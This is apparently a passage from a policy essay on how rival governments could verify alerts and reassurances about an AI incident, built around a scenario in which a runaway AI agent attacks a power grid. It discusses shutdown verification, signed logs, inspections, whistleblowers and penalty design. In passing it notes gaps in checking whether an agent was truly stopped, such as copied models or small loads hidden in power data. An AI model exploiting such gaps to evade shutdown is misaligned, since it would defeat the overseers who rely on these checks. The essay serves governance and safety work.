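Power meters offer a cruder check. Working chips draw more electricity than idle ones, so a meter inside a data centre could expose a false claim that everything there is off. Detailed readings may also show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. They would be little help in checking whether a single agent had been shut down. If the agent ran on 50 of a data centre's 50,000 chips, shutting it down might reduce the load by about 0.1%, which normal variation would probably hide.

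### What the receiver can find out alone

The grid's engineers can examine their own machines without anyone's permission. Within minutes they might confirm that the attack comes from the network addresses in the alert and uses the methods it describes. A match shows that the sender knows about the attack, but a government that had ordered it would know the same things, so the receiver's belief should stay near 60%.

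The engineers also cannot easily find out who is responsible. Harack and colleagues note that states often cannot identify who is attacking them through computer networks, because attackers can hide their location.

Observation is more useful for checking a reassurance. If the sender says it has cut off the agent, the engineers can see whether the attacks on their grid stop, but not whether the agent is still running somewhere and doing something else. Satellite images would not show that either, though infrared images can help find a hidden data centre.

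Intelligence agencies have the best chance of testing the claim that the sender's military was not involved. An intercepted order to a hacking unit could disprove it, much as India's intercepts of Musharraf's calls helped show who was running the Kargil operation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. But an agency with no source in the right unit may never find anything, and one that has a source may not want to reveal it. The receiver could then know that an alert was false without being able to tell the sender or the public why.

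### Inspectors, neutral examiners and insiders

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says governments could carry out on-site inspections now, although these take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Inspectors could confirm that a particular set of computers was off and look for machines missing from the owner's declared list. They could not tell whether someone had copied the model elsewhere before the inspection. The paper also cites earlier work that judged the most demanding kind of audit not yet feasible. Such an audit would include short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception.

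Visits also require the sender to let foreigners into some of its most sensitive buildings. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both governments would build and guard together. The sender would put its records in, the receiver would run tests on them, and only the results would come out. A human examiner could read some of the material but answer each question only with yes or no. Because the examiner would remember the material, Harack and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases the examiner might have to live and work in an isolated place for years.

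An AI examiner might be more practical, since its operators could erase it afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that such a system is one to four years away. Each government would still have to make sure that the other had not tampered with the examiner.

The Asia Society finds that officials with authority lack technical skill. A neutral body could supply that skill, but each government would still need someone who could act quickly on its conclusions.

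Insiders may already know the truth. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. It suggests offering whistleblowers guarantees such as asylum and holding interviews on neutral ground. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. An insider might reveal that a company had falsely told its own government that a runaway model was under control.

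A secret military operation would probably involve far fewer people, all carefully vetted. And as AI takes over more of the engineering, companies may have fewer human witnesses too.

The times in the table below are rough estimates for a single incident. They assume the method is already in place and the sender cooperates where the method requires it.

| Method | Lie it is most likely to catch | Time to an answer | Secrets it exposes | Available today? |
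|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, time-stamped logs | A story rewritten after the event | Minutes to hours | Customers' data and security weaknesses | The tools exist |
| Commitments made before the crisis | Records invented after it began | Seconds to compare, hours or days to interpret | Little until the sender opens the records | Hashing is routine, but the data-centre device is a design |
| Certificates from chips | "We have shut the model down" | Minutes | Models and code, if the protection fails | Limited versions, probably hackable |
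| Power meters in data centres | "The whole site is idle" | Minutes to hours | How much computing the owner does, and when | Meters exist, but the analysis is unfinished |
| The receiver's own network logs | "The attack has stopped" | Minutes | Nothing, unless the receiver shares them | Yes |
| Inspectors | "Those computers are off" | Days | Layout and equipment of the site | Yes, if the sender admits them |
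| Neutral data centre | A false account of what the agent did | Hours to days | Very little, in theory | No |
| Intelligence | "Our military is not involved" | Minutes, months or never | The agency's sources, if it shares the evidence | Yes |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | A cover-up by a company or ministry | Days to months | Trade secrets and the informant's identity | Could start within a year |

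The quick methods mostly test whether something happened or has stopped. In the grid example, the most important claim is about who ordered the attack, and the methods that might test that claim are slow or unreliable. This problem is more serious than the immaturity of the equipment, because better equipment may not fix it.

### Reports that the receiver can check

Specific reports are easier to check. Soviet officials misled the Kennedys with the phrase "offensive weapons" partly because they never had to say which weapons they meant. An agreed reporting form would make such evasion easier to notice. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, the IAPS researchers who proposed that the State Department run the American end of the channel, suggest basing the form on existing work, including the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases.

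A channel between rivals should use a message form that separates what the sender has observed from what it has inferred. The sender could be asked to state when the incident began, who operated the system, which records exist and what the receiver can test immediately. A sender who wrote "our military is not involved" would then have to explain how it knew. An honest official might answer that he had asked the defence ministry and was waiting for a reply, which would be less comforting than the bare denial but more useful.

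The form should not delay the first warning. Slides from a workshop at NIST (2026), the American standards agency, distinguish continuous sharing of safety information from formal incident reporting and incident response. Governments could similarly send a short alert at once and a fuller report within a fixed time. The alert might contain only what the receiver needs to protect itself.

They would also have to decide which incidents to report. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed eight criteria and tried them on ten documented incidents, then varied the details to see when the results would change. Using the criteria, they marked five incidents for international coordination and two for a lower-level alert, and discarded three. Their scheme calls for immediate escalation when model weights are stolen, when AI helps someone with weapons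 of mass destruction, or when the developer loses control, even if nobody has confirmed harm.

For a crisis channel, sending a warning before damage is confirmed is a better rule than waiting. Under California's AI safety law, SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. But a developer may never learn what a thief did with its model, and by the time a government could confirm the damage, the warning might be of little use.

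One of the discarded cases involved military targeting, which existing regulations often exclude. If the US-China channel similarly covered only civilian systems, a government whose military agent had gone wrong would be tempted to claim that the agent was civilian, since it could not use the channel otherwise.

### When the crisis is faster than the check

An agent could black out a region before anyone checked its logs. Baker and colleagues estimate that governments can usually make a check several times faster if they accept roughly proportional costs. But in their examples, checks happen every few days to every few months, and a crisis might last 20 minutes.

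Secrecy makes verification harder. The sender could prove a good deal within an hour by letting the receiver's engineers into its live systems, but the engineers would also learn how its models work and where its networks are weak. A summary would protect those secrets but prove very little. A neutral data centre might protect the secrets and still provide proof, but the sender would need time to move the records there and both sides would need time to test them. Harack and colleagues add that the receiver generally wants to inspect records after a short delay, while the sender may prefer a long one because old records are less sensitive.

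The receiver can learn something from a refusal to share records, but honest governments may also refuse in order to protect secrets. Suppose 30% of honest senders and 90% of liars would refuse. A refusal should then lower the receiver's confidence in the alert from 60% to 33%. If honest senders refused as often as liars, a refusal should not change the receiver's confidence.

#### Preparing the evidence

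Governments can do some of the work before a crisis. If the receiver already holds the hashes and knows which engineers to call, the remaining delay is the time needed to fetch and read the records. Harack and colleagues think monitoring devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and install. Elmgren and Koh want the two offices to exchange routine messages to keep the channel working. These could include drills in which one side opens an old record and the other checks it under a time limit.

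Preparation does more to help an honest government prove its case than to catch a dishonest one, because a dishonest government can act from unmonitored machines. It is still valuable because, in the grid example, an honest sender that could not prove its innocence might suffer retaliation for an accident.

#### Taking steps that can be undone

The receiver can start with measures that make sense whether or not the attack is an accident. Grid operators could cut outside connections, cancel stolen passwords and run equipment by hand. They can do this without believing the alert, and they can reverse most of it the next day.

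Such measures have drawbacks, and someone may send a false alert to get the recipient to take them. Some are also harder to reverse than they look. For example, a patient on a ventilator may not survive a power cut.

Governments should be even more careful about building a shared emergency switch for pausing dangerous AI systems. Harack and colleagues warn that an adversary could misuse such a switch to gain an advantage in war or industry. But if a few states could veto its use, it might hardly ever operate.

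The receiver can also ask the sender to act rather than explain itself. If the company can cut off the agent's computers or accounts, the sender should order it to do so immediately. An honest government would want to do this anyway, while one hiding an attack would have to give up the operation to keep its story believable. Stopping the attack is therefore closer to a costly signal than another assurance. It proves less if the attackers already have what they wanted, but it still helps the grid.

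#### Asking someone else

A second channel is a good defence against forgery. If an alert arrives on the AI line, the receiver can call the foreign ministry, the military line or the company that runs the agent to confirm it, so an impostor would have to control all of them.

A second source is a weaker defence against a lie that starts with the country's leader. The foreign minister and the general may both repeat what their president told them, and both may believe it, as Dobrynin apparently did. A second source is an independent check only if it has its own evidence. A company engineer looking at the agent's logs would be better than another diplomat, if the engineer is free to speak. A third country whose networks the agent had also attacked might be better still.

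#### Refusing to take major action on a message alone

Suppose the receiver would lose 100 units by retaliating against an accident and 10 by waiting a day during a deliberate attack. If it is 60% confident that the alert is true, the expected loss is 60 from retaliating and 4 from waiting. After one failed check, when the chance of an accident is 25%, the expected losses are still 25 and 7.5. Retaliating has the lower expected loss only when the chance of an accident falls below about 9%, which would take two failed independent checks.

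These numbers support a rule against taking irreversible action on an unverified message. The rule should also cover reassurances, so that a receiver does not stand down its defences just because the other side says the danger has passed. The receiver could still defend itself while it waits for verification.

A rival who knew about the rule could exploit it by attacking, sending an excuse and using the hours of restraint to do more damage. The rule is so safest when the receiver's defences can limit what an attacker gains during the wait. If each day of delay caused a loss of 200 units instead of 10, the receiver in the example should retaliate at once, even with a 60% chance that the attack was an accident. No government is likely to keep a promise of restraint under those conditions.

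Still, a few hours can matter. Leaders used the Moscow-Washington hotline during wars in 1967, 1971 and 1973, and an article in China-US Focus argues that it gave them time to avoid irreversible decisions more than once. A message that nobody can verify may be worth having if it leads the receiver to spend an hour checking before firing.

#### Following up every alert

A check can deter future lies even if it finishes a week after the crisis. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum where the United States and China would agree on notification procedures and hold consultations and reviews after incidents. They base its structure on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea.

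Baker and colleagues describe what a verifier could do if the evidence remained ambiguous. It could ask for clarification, then investigate the particular organisation or site, and then ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the other side switch off some of its computers during the investigation, which would be burdensome. Partial penalties are also possible. These steps would take much longer than the grid crisis, but they would give the sender a reason to preserve its records.

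Reviews could substantially increase a liar's expected loss. In the earlier example, that loss was about 1.3 units for a sender who expected exposure only after a year, and then an even chance of passing the lie off as a mistake. If reviews reliably exposed false reports within a month, it would rise to about 4 units, even with the same chance of passing them off as mistakes. Reviewing every alert would also be less insulting than starting a review only when somebody suspected a lie.

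### Would penalties silence honest governments?

Penalties for false reports could easily make the channel worse. Early alerts will often contain errors, and a government that fears punishment can avoid it by saying nothing. Governments already have plenty of other reasons to hide accidents. Harack and colleagues give the example of the Soviet government, which tried to keep the 1986 Chernobyl meltdown secret.

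Suppose that sending an early alert is worth 1 unit to an honest government, that one alert in ten is wrong, and that the penalty for a wrong alert is 20. The expected penalty is 2, so the government should keep quiet. Now suppose that the penalty applies only to deliberate lies, and that investigators mistake one honest error in ten for a lie. The expected penalty falls to 0.2, and the alert is worth sending. A liar with an even chance of exposure would still face an expected penalty of 10.

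Aviation does more to protect people who report problems. Gomez and colleagues cite the international rules for investigating air accidents, under which investigators examine near misses without assigning blame. Rival governments could do the same for technical mistakes, but they could hardly promise not to blame each other for an attack disguised as an accident.

A penalty for deliberate lies would be hard to apply because it requires evidence of what the principal knew. Investigators could more easily prove that someone had altered a record, destroyed it or left a known error uncorrected. The two governments could excuse a mistake if the sender corrected it promptly and supported the correction with its original records, and penalize only tampering and cover-ups. A liar might abuse this rule by sending a false reassurance and "correcting" it once it had served its purpose. To prevent that,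 the sender would have to show when it learned the truth, and earlier commitments could help establish the date.

Failing to report an incident should also carry some risk. Baker and colleagues suggest that if a government had a duty to report violations on its territory and didn't, others could treat the failure as a sign that it was complicit. That would be unfair to a government that hadn't noticed the violation, so the presumption should be weak at first. But if hiding an incident has no consequences and misreporting one has serious consequences, even honest officials will learn not to use the channel.
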